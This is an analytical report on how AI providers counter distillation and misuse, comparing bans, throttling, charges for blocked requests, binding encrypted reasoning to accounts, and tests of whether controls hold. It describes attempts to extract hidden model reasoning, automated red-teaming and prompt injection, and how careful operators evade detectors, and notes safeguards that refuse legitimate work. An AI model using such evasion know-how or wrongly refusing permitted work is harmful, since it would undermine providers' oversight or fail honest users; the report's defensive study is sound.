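Besides banning an account, the most familiar response to misuse, providers can refuse a single request, slow the account down or ask its owner for identification. They can also change the product so that an adversary who keeps access gets less out of it. The best choice depends on how sure the provider is that it has found misuse, how much damage a delay would allow, and how badly a mistake would hurt an honest customer.

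### Seven responses compared

| Response | Speed | How easily the provider can undo it | What the adversary learns | Harm to a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Immediate | Easily; the user can try again | Which request failed | One lost answer, or many if the same work keeps setting off the filter |
| Slow the account | Immediate | Very easily | Little at first, since it can look like an ordinary rate limit | Delay |
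| Demand identity | Hours or days | Partly; the user has already handed over the documents | That the account is under suspicion | Less privacy, and no access without the right documents |
| Charge for blocked requests | Builds up with each attempt | Easily, with a refund | Which requests failed | Usually a small bill for nothing |
| Ban one account | Immediate once the provider decides | Easily for the account, but not for the lost work | That something gave the account away | Loss of the service, and perhaps of a product built on it |
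| Ban a network | Days or weeks of investigation first | Slowly, one account at a time | That the accounts shared a visible trait | The same loss for everyone linked by mistake |
| Withhold what the adversary wants | Months to build, then immediate | With difficulty, once developers have adapted their software | How the product now works | Extra work or a less useful product, even for customers nobody suspected |

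When a single answer could do serious harm, the provider has to refuse the request before doing anything else. The other measures mainly make repeated misuse slower or more expensive.

A provider can also combine these responses. It might refuse a request at once, slow the account while an investigator looks for similar accounts, and ban the whole group later. Asking for proof of identity fits between the slowdown and the ban because it gives honest customers a chance to clear themselves. It is much less effective against a buyer who has already paid someone else to pass the check.

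### How sure to be before a ban

Suppose that an abusive account will do $100 of damage if the provider leaves it alone. A ban prevents all of the damage and a slowdown prevents half. A mistaken ban costs an honest customer $900 in lost work, while a mistaken slowdown costs $10. If p is the chance that the account is abusive, the average benefit of each response in dollars is

ban: 100p − 900(1 − p)

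slowdown: 50p − 10(1 − p)

The slowdown is better than doing nothing once p exceeds about 17%. The ban is better than doing nothing above 90%, but it is better than the slowdown only above about 95%. A provider with a milder option should therefore want more evidence before it bans anyone. In the earlier example of linked accounts, 71% of the flagged accounts belonged to the operator, so by these figures the provider should slow the group down but not ban it.

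For questions about dangerous biology, even a small chance of misuse can justify a refusal. If a harmful answer might do $1 million of damage and a mistaken refusal costs a scientist $50, refusing makes sense once the chance of misuse passes one in 20,000. Almost everyone refused at that threshold will be honest, so the provider needs to offer them another way to get an answer.

### Anthropic's October programme

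On 12 October 2026, Anthropic described a programme against distillation that combines most of these responses. It restricts how Claude's reasoning can move between accounts, conversations and models, and uses the two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract that reasoning. It also bans persistent abusers, caps their usage or charges them for blocked requests. According to KultureGeek, the classifier covered Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1 at the time of the announcement. Anthropic plans to add it to any future model strong enough to attract distillers.

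The Straits Times reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The 90% to 99% fall in harvested data comes from this figure, which Anthropic measured on its own platform. It doesn't count the final answers that distillers also collect.

Anthropic lost some revenue because the programme turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would have brought in $5 million.

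Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. It does this only where it puts the filter's false-positive rate below 0.1%. The purpose is to make repeated attempts expensive. If a successful attempt costs c, a blocked one costs b, and a share s of attempts succeed, the operator pays on average

c + b(1 − s) / s

for each success. With c = $0.05 and s = 1%, a success costs five cents if blocked attempts are free. If each blocked attempt costs two cents, the price rises to about $2.03. The charge therefore works best alongside a filter that already stops nearly everything. It also uses up a reseller's free credits faster. But it doesn't deter a thief with a stolen key, because the bill goes to the key's owner.

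Honest customers pay for mistaken blocks too, as Clubic points out. Most would pay very little. A customer who sends 100,000 requests a month and has 0.1% of them wrongly blocked would pay $2 at two cents per block. At the same volume and price, a customer whose ordinary work sets off the filter 5% of the time would pay $100, and automatic retries would add a charge for each blocked attempt.

Even with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, far more than one charge in a thousand can be a mistake. In the earlier example, that rate produced about 10,000 mistaken blocks a day. If distillers made 10,000 attempts on the same day and the filter stopped them all, half the blocked requests would come from honest users. Charging for blocked requests also weakens the provider's incentive to avoid mistakes, because it loses less revenue from wrongly blocking a good customer if it can bill for the block.

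### Tying the reasoning to its conversation and account

The restrictions on reasoning depend less on finding the right accounts than any other part of the programme does. In a long conversation, the customer's program sends the earlier messages back to the API with every request, along with Claude's earlier reasoning, which Anthropic encrypts in what it calls thinking blocks. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, which spares it from storing the reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware. Customers can't read the encrypted blocks, but distillers found ways to make models write out reasoning that the encryption should have kept hidden.

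Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's main countermeasure. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If anything before the block has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, and Claude then continues without them.

On Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a second check allows only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, to use it. Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same parent organisation. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it and continues without it. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its stronger models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

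An operator can replace a banned account with a new one that can do everything the old one could, unless the provider binds each encrypted block of reasoning to a single account. Binding applies to the replacement from its first request, so it can't use the old account's blocks. For example, an operator might have 100 accounts, each with 1,000 stored blocks, and lose 60 accounts to bans. If any account can use any block, the remaining 40 accounts can still use all 100,000. With binding, they can use only 40,000, and opening new accounts doesn't restore the rest. Binding therefore makes bans more useful, because each ban removes the use of an account's stored reasoning as well as access through that account.

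OpenAI has taken the same approach. According to OKdiario, with GPT-6.2 the company ties reasoning to the conversation history, discards that reasoning if someone rewrites an earlier message, and stops older models from reading it.

These rules protect reasoning from earlier requests, but they can't stop someone from persuading a model to reveal its reasoning as it answers the current request, since that reasoning is still in the right conversation and account. To prevent this, OpenAI relies on training the model to refuse and on classifiers that check inputs and outputs. In OpenAI's tests with automated attackers, such attempts succeeded 22.9% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

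The change has inconvenienced honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing its earlier turns with a summary, which is called compaction, and Anthropic thinks this is probably the most common reason that software needs changing. Programs that insert reminders or switch tools partway through a conversation may also break. Anthropic offers its own versions of compaction and tool changes, both in beta. Dropping the reasoning avoids the error but can use many more output tokens, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. Keeping the history consistent also benefits developers, because the API can reuse more cached text, which lowers costs and waiting time.

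Anthropic reduced the disruption by starting with new accounts, where it sees the most distillation. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule against editing earlier context covers only API accounts created since 31 August, but it covers everyone on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The exemption helped established customers, but it also gave distillers a reason to want older accounts.

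### What distillers can still learn

Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, customers can still see its final answers, and a student model can learn a good deal from those. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was trained on the exact reasoning, and the other on what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After a first round of training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when the students could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and did worse when they had less. OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results also suggest that someone copying a model this way can make up much of the difference with more training.

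Some distillers don't need the model's reasoning. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, meaning that Claude graded the answers of a model in training. A grade can be a single number with no reasoning attached, so binding reasoning to an account doesn't prevent this. A provider has to recognise the grading or limit how much of it one customer can do.

OpenAI's usage policy, in force since 20 November, forbids customers to use its models to supply labels, scores, rankings or corrections for training a competing model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). The ban also covers anyone who pays someone else to collect this material. The rule gives OpenAI clear grounds to act against collectors, but OpenAI still has to detect them by other means.

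### Banning whole networks

OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, the largest regular enforcement effort against distillation that either company has described. The pace rose markedly over the summer. When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts and shares indicators with other model providers. Its response to the July campaign included restrictions, suspensions and tighter checks on new registrations, so the weekly figures shouldn't be read as a count of bans alone.

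Banning a whole network of accounts is meant to leave distillers with less material, at a higher cost and a slower pace, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article compares the policy to collective punishment, since one exposed account can get every connected account banned. This makes a network ban effective, but one false link can also make an honest customer lose an account whose own requests were harmless.

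At this scale, even a low error rate affects many people. If OpenAI acted against 10,000 accounts in a week and 1% of the decisions were wrong, 100 honest customers would need a way to get their accounts back.

### Appeals

Suppose half of those 100 customers appeal, and so do 5% of the 9,900 fraudulent account holders. Reviewers then receive 545 appeals, of which 50 (about 9%) are honest. At 20 minutes each, the appeals would take about 180 hours, a week's work for four or five people. A large company can staff that, but the workload would grow if operators used AI to write a convincing appeal for every account they lost.

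Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to honest customers. If 50 of those customers appeal and reviewers restore 40 of their accounts, the provider will have overturned 0.4% of its bans. It might take that as its error rate, although 1% of the bans were wrong. To estimate its error rate more accurately, the provider should also review a random sample of uncontested bans.

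An honest customer can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. The developer who blamed a VPN for his suspension could only guess at the cause. But an operator given a detailed reason would know what to change. A provider could give the general category, such as suspected resale, without naming the signal, and ask for evidence that an honest business would already have. A company that had been comparing models, for example, could show its test plan and results.

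The customer also needs a reviewer who can change the result. OpenAI's staff can't override a failed identity check, so someone with a genuine but unsupported document gains nothing by appealing. Similarly, customer support at first couldn't compensate the customer affected by the HERMES.md billing error. Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, and it could refund the charge automatically whenever it finds that the filter was wrong, so that customers wouldn't depend on support for a refund.

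Waiting for a decision can be the worst part of a review for a business whose customers depend on the model. When the evidence is moderate, a provider could let the account keep running at a low rate limit during the review. An honest business would then have a slow product for a few days rather than no product, and a distiller would gain little from the delay.

### Stricter rules for riskier accounts

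Providers can respond to the same request differently depending on who sends it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, for accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, the model follows a version of its rules under which it refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. OpenAI also monitors more context for high-risk users to catch misuse that a narrower view would miss.

A provider could reasonably answer a request from one account and refuse the same request from another if the second account was already more likely to belong to an attacker. Suppose an attacker is 50 times as likely as a defender to ask for help with a certain software flaw. If one in 10,000 ordinary accounts belongs to an attacker, the request raises the chance that the account asking is an attacker's to about 0.5%. If one in 20 accounts in a high-risk group belongs to an attacker, the same request raises the chance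 to about 72%.

This approach depends on sorting accounts accurately, but *Path to Astra* doesn't explain what makes an account higher risk. If a VPN or an unusual payment method counts towards it, honest people who use either will get a less helpful model. The score can also reinforce itself. A customer in the high-risk group gets more refusals, and if the provider counts refusals as evidence of risk, the customer will stay in that group.

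Vetted access instead gives trusted users more than the default. OpenAI decided to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity skills first to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. With this access, the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In its default form, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might block legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

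In biology, the user's identity can matter more than the request. In Anthropic's case of the grant application on orthopoxviruses, a stricter classifier would also have refused a real virologist, and a looser one would have helped a stranger using a reseller's account. A provider could refuse such requests by default and allow them from people who can show where they work and why they need the help. A virologist could do that in an afternoon, but the reseller's customer would have to give up the anonymity the account provided.

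Vetting users favours people at established institutions. A biologist at a small company or an independent security researcher may have the same need but fewer documents to prove it. A vetted account is also more valuable to steal, and vetting only confirms who the user was on the day of the check. Providers therefore have good reason to require short-lived credentials and keep monitoring vetted accounts, even though their users have earned more trust.

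### Where the misuse goes next

A successful response may move the misuse elsewhere. Suppose distillers collect 100 units of data from one provider, and its new defences cut this to 10. If they get 45 of the missing 90 from other companies, the total has fallen by 45%, not 90%. Anthropic's reported fall in extracted reasoning doesn't measure this shift, because it covers only Anthropic's own platform.

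Displacing a distiller to a weaker model is still a partial success, because the distiller will often get worse data. But much of the danger can remain. After Claude Fable's safeguards held, Zhipu turned to Opus 4.6 and another company's model. According to The Tribune, GLM-5.3, the model Zhipu was developing, can build a complete cyberattack from a software flaw. A US standards centre assessed it as the most capable model for cyber operations among those whose weights anyone can download.

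The same model can also be better protected on one access route than another. At the end of September, OpenAI still had to make sure that partner-hosted versions of its models had the same protections as its own service. Anthropic's rules on reasoning cover accounts on its own platform and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which gives a distiller one less reason to switch between them.

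### Common rules

A distiller can copy the least protected model that is good enough, so the companies want others to adopt similar defences. Anthropic says model developers and cloud platforms have to act together. OpenAI wants closer coordination among developers, deployment partners and governments, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks, which would help them agree on which to fix first.

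Any shared standard must allow lawful distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. A standard that treated every large collection of answers as an attack would catch customers who had permission.

Since 20 November, OpenAI has required model routers and gateways that give other people direct access to its models to get its authorisation in advance. Applications that only build a model into their own features are exempt. A proxy reseller is unlikely to apply, but OpenAI can now close a service for lacking authorisation without proving what each of its users was doing. The burden falls mainly on small, lawful gateways, which depend on OpenAI even though it may also compete with them.

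凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has also asked the US Congress for legislation and stronger export controls. A provider's ban doesn't take back answers that a laboratory has already collected, but export controls could slow the training that uses them by making advanced chips scarce. However, such measures would affect whole companies or countries, even if they were based on a mistake about who was responsible.

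### The critics' case

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation adds to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives one reason to expect a large effect. The stages of training reinforce each other, so each better model makes the next one easier to build, and copying lets a rival avoid doing every stage itself. This explains how distillation could matter a great deal, but it doesn't measure the effect. OpenAI's experiment with the two students comes closer, but it shows only what exact reasoning adds to ordinary answers, not how well a Chinese laboratory would have done without either.

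Other critics object that the companies are condemning a normal practice. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, whose author helped build the open Olmo models, those models learned partly from closed ones, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models. Court proceedings between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. The article describes using closed APIs for distillation as a long-standing grey area.

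OpenAI's policy affects competition because it forbids training a rival model, even one with good safeguards. A rule meant only for safety could allow distillation by a developer that matched OpenAI's safeguards. The policy also shields OpenAI from cheaper competitors, including American ones that have nothing to do with fraudulent accounts.

Companies that complain about misuse may be criticized for their own use of other people's work. OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek in early 2025 drew scorn. *Distilling the arguments down* cites a headline in which 404 Media mocked OpenAI for being angry that data may have been stolen from it when, in the outlet's view, OpenAI had itself stolen that data. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic met a similar response in 2026, having agreed the previous September to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

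That settlement concerned pirated copies. The court had treated training on copyrighted books as fair use, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* explains. If Anthropic may learn from a book it has bought, it is harder to see why another company shouldn't use distillation to learn from answers it has paid for. But the use of fraudulent accounts weakens the distillers' case, as piracy weakened Anthropic's. The AI companies' past conduct makes their complaint about copying less persuasive, but it doesn't excuse the fraud.

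Models have also become less open. Google used to show users the reasoning traces of its Gemini models, and some prominent early research on reasoning built on them. Google then hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Without the traces, customers also lose a way to check how a model reached its answer. A provider could offer full traces to vetted researchers, much as OpenAI gives vetted defenders access to advanced cybersecurity capabilities, but it would then be choosing who gets to study its models.

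## Testing whether a control holds

When a provider announces that a new control works, it usually gives a percentage, such as the share of attacks that got through or the fall in misuse since the control began. How strongly that percentage supports the claim depends on how the provider measured it. A control can score very well against old attacks even if adversaries will get past it within a week, and a measurement of real traffic leaves out any misuse the provider didn't notice.

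### Replay tests and adaptive tests

In a replay test, the provider runs recorded attacks against the new control and counts how many it stops. In an adaptive test, the tester sees what the control blocks and may change the attack.

Suppose a provider records 1,000 prompts from a distillation campaign, writes a rule to recognise them and then replays them. The rule blocks 980, so 2% get through. A tester then rewords the 980 blocked prompts, and 390 of them get through. That brings the total to 410 of the 1,000, so the provider could truthfully report that either 2% or 41% got past the rule.

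Replaying recorded prompts against a new rule gives a lower bypass rate than testing it with attackers who can adapt, because whoever wrote the prompts had no reason to avoid a rule that didn't exist yet. The provider also wrote the rule from those same prompts, and its records contain only the attacks it had noticed.

The difference can be stated more formally. If S(d, a) is the success rate of attack a against defence d, a replay test measures S(new defence, old attack). An adaptive test tries to find

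max S(new defence, a)

over every attack a that the adversary could afford. The maximum can't be lower than the result for any single attack, so a replay either matches the true risk or understates it. An adaptive test can understate it too, since the tester may not find the best attack.

Replays can still confirm that a repair works and that a later update hasn't undone it. In July 2026, outside researchers extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers were "unable to launch the same attacks", according to Tom's Hardware. That was a good result, but it covered only those attacks. OpenAI's repairs missed the related weakness that it fixed in October.

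Research on making answers less useful as training data has had the same problem. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies tested these defences on a passive student model, which learns equally from every answer it collects. The paper's adaptive student gives more weight to the answers it estimates are more helpful. Against leading defences, this raised the student's accuracy on two sets of maths problems by roughly 50% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 20% to 30%. The researchers call this a lower bound because the student sent no new questions, and a real distiller could do more.

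The leading defence looked much stronger against a passive student, but its advantage narrowed considerably against an adaptive one. It also made the teacher model take 2.9 times as long to answer on one of the problem sets, compared with 1.6 times for a simpler defence that Allouah and colleagues designed. A provider that relied on the passive test might therefore accept slower answers for protection it wouldn't get.

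An adaptive test is only as strong as the attacker it simulates. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that changes the style of a model's reasoning. An older paraphrasing tool failed to remove these changes, and student models trained on the paraphrased text still did badly. But that kind of tool mostly rewords and reorders sentences, so the paper also simulates an adversary who uses a modern language model, which can rewrite the whole text.

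The choice of attacker made an even larger difference in the tests reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find weaknesses such as prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in emails, websites or files. It found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. If OpenAI had used only human testers, its models would have looked far safer. Because OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's results in training, its models may have learned to resist only GPT-Red's attacks, so a fair final test needs a different attacker.

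### OpenAI's November 2026 evaluation

According to OKdiario, OpenAI tested its protections for hidden reasoning by having six attacker models run automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra under the new ones.

| What the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Average attempts per success, before and after |
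|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | About 2, then 500 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 4, then 111 |

These are large improvements, and an adaptive test is much better evidence for them than a replay would be. However, the most quoted figure, a 270-fold drop in the success rate for earlier reasoning, overstates the effect on an adversary who can choose between the two routes. At five cents an attempt, the cheaper route used to be earlier reasoning, at about nine cents per success, and is now current reasoning, at about $5.60. If both are equally useful for training, the adversary's cost per success has risen about 60-fold.

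Even $5.60 may overstate the adversary's cost, because the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If one technique in 111 always works, the adversary pays for the search once and then reuses that technique for five cents per attempt. The laboratory that tried 12,000 ways to extract Claude's reasoning took this approach. A provider should also report how often the best technique succeeds when repeated.

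The average success rate of six attackers can be low even when one of them is strong. If five never recovered current reasoning and the sixth succeeded 5.4% of the time, the average would be only 0.9%, but a real adversary would use the sixth.

The number of attempts also affects how precisely a test measures the success rate. Two successes in 1,000 independent attempts give a rate of 0.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%. If 100,000 attempts gave the same rate, that range would be much narrower.

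OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. It is now applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would show how much of the gain comes from the safeguards alone.

The evaluation covers the protections around each request: the model's training to refuse, the classifiers and the API's rules on reusing reasoning. It leaves out the investigators who look for coordinated accounts, so a real operator might do worse than the attackers in the test. A real operator might also do better by opening new accounts, switching to a version of the model on a partner's platform or spending months looking for a weakness nobody has considered, none of which the evaluation covers.

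### Five measures worth reporting

No single figure covers both how well a control stops adversaries and how much it costs honest customers. Five measures together come closer.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the first abusive request to the block | Leaving out campaigns that nobody found |
| Time until the operator returns | Time from the block to the operator's next successful request | Not recognising the operator behind new accounts |
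| Adversary's cost per useful response | All spending on accounts, tokens and failed attempts, divided by the number of responses worth keeping | Assuming that the operator pays full price |
| False positives per honest account | Share of honest accounts wrongly restricted in a month | Counting only customers who win an appeal |
| Displacement | Misuse that appears on other routes or at other companies after the control begins | Checking only the provider's own platform |

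An average or a best case is not enough to show how quickly a provider detects misuse. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic often bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign starts, while KultureGeek says this happens sometimes. Suppose a provider stops 90 campaigns after two hours and ten after 27 days. The median is two hours, but the mean is nearly three days, and the ten slow cases may account for most of the stolen data.

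The number of exchanges before a campaign is detected can matter more than how long detection takes. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but counted more than 13 million exchanges in the campaign. A provider could report how many exchanges came before detection and how many came after.

The time until an operator returns is the hardest of these to observe. If an operator comes back with new cards, new addresses and different prompts, the provider may wrongly record the block as permanent. The measure is reliable only for operators the provider could recognise if they returned. The time to return and the time to detection together determine the share of time an operator has access.

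To calculate the cost per useful response, the provider has to decide which responses are useful. Interconnects calls the number of responses a crude measure of impact, because adding a teacher model's responses to the training data sometimes makes a student model worse. The provider could train a small student model on the responses a campaign collected and measure the improvement. Suppose a campaign spends $10,000 on 200,000 responses and half are useful, so each useful response costs 10 cents. If a new control leaves the number of responses unchanged but reduces the useful share to a tenth, the cost rises to 50 cents, an effect that counting responses would miss.

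A low false-positive rate per request can still mean that a control wrongly blocks many honest customers. If the rate is 0.1% and errors are independent, an account that sends ten requests in a month has a 1% chance of at least one wrong block that month. A coding agent that sends 2,880 requests in a day has a 94% chance of at least one that day.

### What a fall in detected misuse leaves out

A provider can count only the misuse it detects. If new defences cause some distillers to stop and others to hide better, both changes lower the count.

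Suppose the provider used to detect a share d₁ of all misuse and now detects a share d₂. If the amount it detects has fallen by a fraction f, the misuse that remains, as a share of the original total, is

(1 − f) × d₁ / d₂.

The table assumes that the provider originally detected 90% of the misuse.

| Share detected now | True fall if detected misuse fell 90% | True fall if detected misuse fell 99% |
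|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 30% | 70% | 97% |
| 9% | None | 90% |

If detection has become ten times worse, reported misuse can therefore fall by 90% when actual misuse hasn't fallen at all. That is an extreme case, but some loss of detection is likely when adversaries adapt, and the provider can't calculate d₂ from its detected cases alone.

Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's enforcement against distillation rose markedly over the summer of 2026. That could mean distillers opened more accounts, OpenAI got better at finding them, or both. In the July campaign, OpenAI's count of users more than tripled because staff searched for related prompts, not because the campaign grew.

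Anthropic reported a fall of 90% to 99% in its own estimate of how many reasoning tokens identified distillers extracted on its platform. This estimate is closer to the harm than a count of bans, since a provider can ban thousands of accounts without reducing what distillers collect. But it leaves out any distillers Anthropic hasn't identified. If the classifiers that block extraction also help to measure it, a request that gets past them could also be missing from the estimate.

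The summary attached to Anthropic's announcement claims a reduction of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation", but the estimate does not cover final answers or distillation that moved to other providers.

Campaigns rise and fall on their own, so comparing traffic after a change with a peak, such as Alibaba's busiest day, when its traffic was far above normal, would show a fall even if the new defences did nothing. A better comparison would use a long period before the change, or accounts that the new rules didn't yet cover. Anthropic applied some of its restrictions only to accounts created since 31 August, so it could compare new accounts with older ones. That comparison could also mislead, because distillers who moved to older accounts would make the restrictions look more effective than they were.

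Anthropic published its result on 12 October, six weeks after those restrictions began. According to Radar Digital, the company acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to bypass the full set of defences, and doesn't know how long the improvement will last. The figure is good evidence that the defences disrupted the distillers Anthropic knew about, but much weaker evidence about total distillation or about what will happen once those distillers have had a few months to adapt.

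### Estimating what nobody detected

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked animals in a later catch. A provider can use this method, called capture-recapture, with two detectors in place of the two catches.

Suppose that one detector looks at payment records and flags 600 abusive accounts, while another looks at prompts and flags 500. They have 300 accounts in common. Together they have found

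600 + 500 − 300 = 800 accounts.

The prompt detector found 300 of the 600 accounts in the payment detector's list, or half. If it also finds half of all abusive accounts, its 500 must be half the total. The estimate is therefore

600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000 accounts,

which means that both detectors missed 200.

The estimate depends on the detectors being independent, meaning that an account one of them misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If neither detector can find another 1,000 accounts, perhaps because they use stolen keys and send ordinary-looking questions, the three counts and the estimate of 1,000 stay the same. But the true total is 2,000, and the detectors have missed 1,200 accounts instead of 200.

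A partial blind spot has a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 careless operators and 1,000 careful ones have one account each, and each detector catches 90% of the careless operators and 10% of the careful ones. Each detector flags 1,000 accounts, and 820 of these are flagged by both, so together they flag 1,180. The estimated total is about 1,220, which suggests that the detectors missed only about 40 accounts. They actually missed 820, nearly all belonging to careful operators. This method is therefore most likely to leave out the operators who adapt best.

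Other mistakes push the estimate up. If 100 of the accounts on each list are honest and appear on only that list, the correct calculation is 500 × 400 / 300, or about 667, instead of 1,000. Staff therefore have to review the flags before using them. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of misuse overlap less than independent ones would, which also makes the estimate too high.

A provider can reduce the risk of a shared blind spot by choosing accounts at random for close examination. An operator's skill at hiding doesn't affect whether its account is selected, although the examination can still miss misuse. Because misuse is rare, even a large sample may contain few abusive accounts. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten.

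Testers can also run accounts that imitate abusers. If the ordinary detectors find 70 of 100 such accounts, the provider has a direct estimate of its detection rate, but only for the methods the testers thought to imitate. As with the attackers in OpenAI's evaluation, the result depends on how resourceful the testers are.

### What outside evaluators can check

An outside evaluator can test a model's behaviour with little more than a customer's access. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) describes how the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The tests covered jailbreaks, false statements, obedience to conflicting instructions and scheming. An evaluator could test the protections around hidden reasoning in much the same way, as the researchers who reported weaknesses to OpenAI effectively did.

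Account controls are harder to test from outside. An honest evaluator can't open hundreds of accounts under false names without the provider's permission, because this would break its rules and could look like real abuse. With permission, the evaluator and provider could agree on a number of accounts, a budget and a period of several weeks. Only a few people at the provider should know about the test, because investigators who expect it may watch more closely than usual. The provider would also need a way to stop the test quickly if it interfered with a real investigation.

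Outsiders can observe some effects without the provider's help. If a control makes access more expensive, resellers should eventually raise their prices or offer less. If a service like Poison Claude still charged the same low prices several months after a new control began, that would be reason to doubt that the control had raised its costs. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because some resellers secretly substitute another model.

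False positives are hard to measure from outside the provider. Banned customers may complain in public, but outsiders can't tell how many others were banned or which complaints are honest. An evaluator with access to the provider's records could review a random sample of bans. If 10 of 500 were mistakes, the share of all bans that were mistaken would be about 2%, and probably between 1% and 4%.

The same method works badly for measuring how much misuse nobody flagged. If one unflagged account in 10,000 is abusive, a random sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no abusive accounts. Finding none would rule out only rates above about 0.6%, which is 60 times the assumed rate.

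The provider may also not have the records, because of zero data retention contracts or 30-day limits on logs. An evaluator who arrives two months after a campaign may have to rely on the provider's summary. The evaluator could ask the provider to preserve a sample of records at the start of the test, with customers' names removed. The evaluator could also ask the provider to define a successful attack before anyone sees the results.

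Detecting displacement requires records from several companies. If distillers leave one provider for another, an evaluator who works only with the first will conclude that its control worked. The companies already share indicators of misuse, so they could let the same evaluator check whether operators blocked by one company appeared at the others in the following weeks. Even then, the evaluator would miss any operator who had changed every indicator the companies shared.
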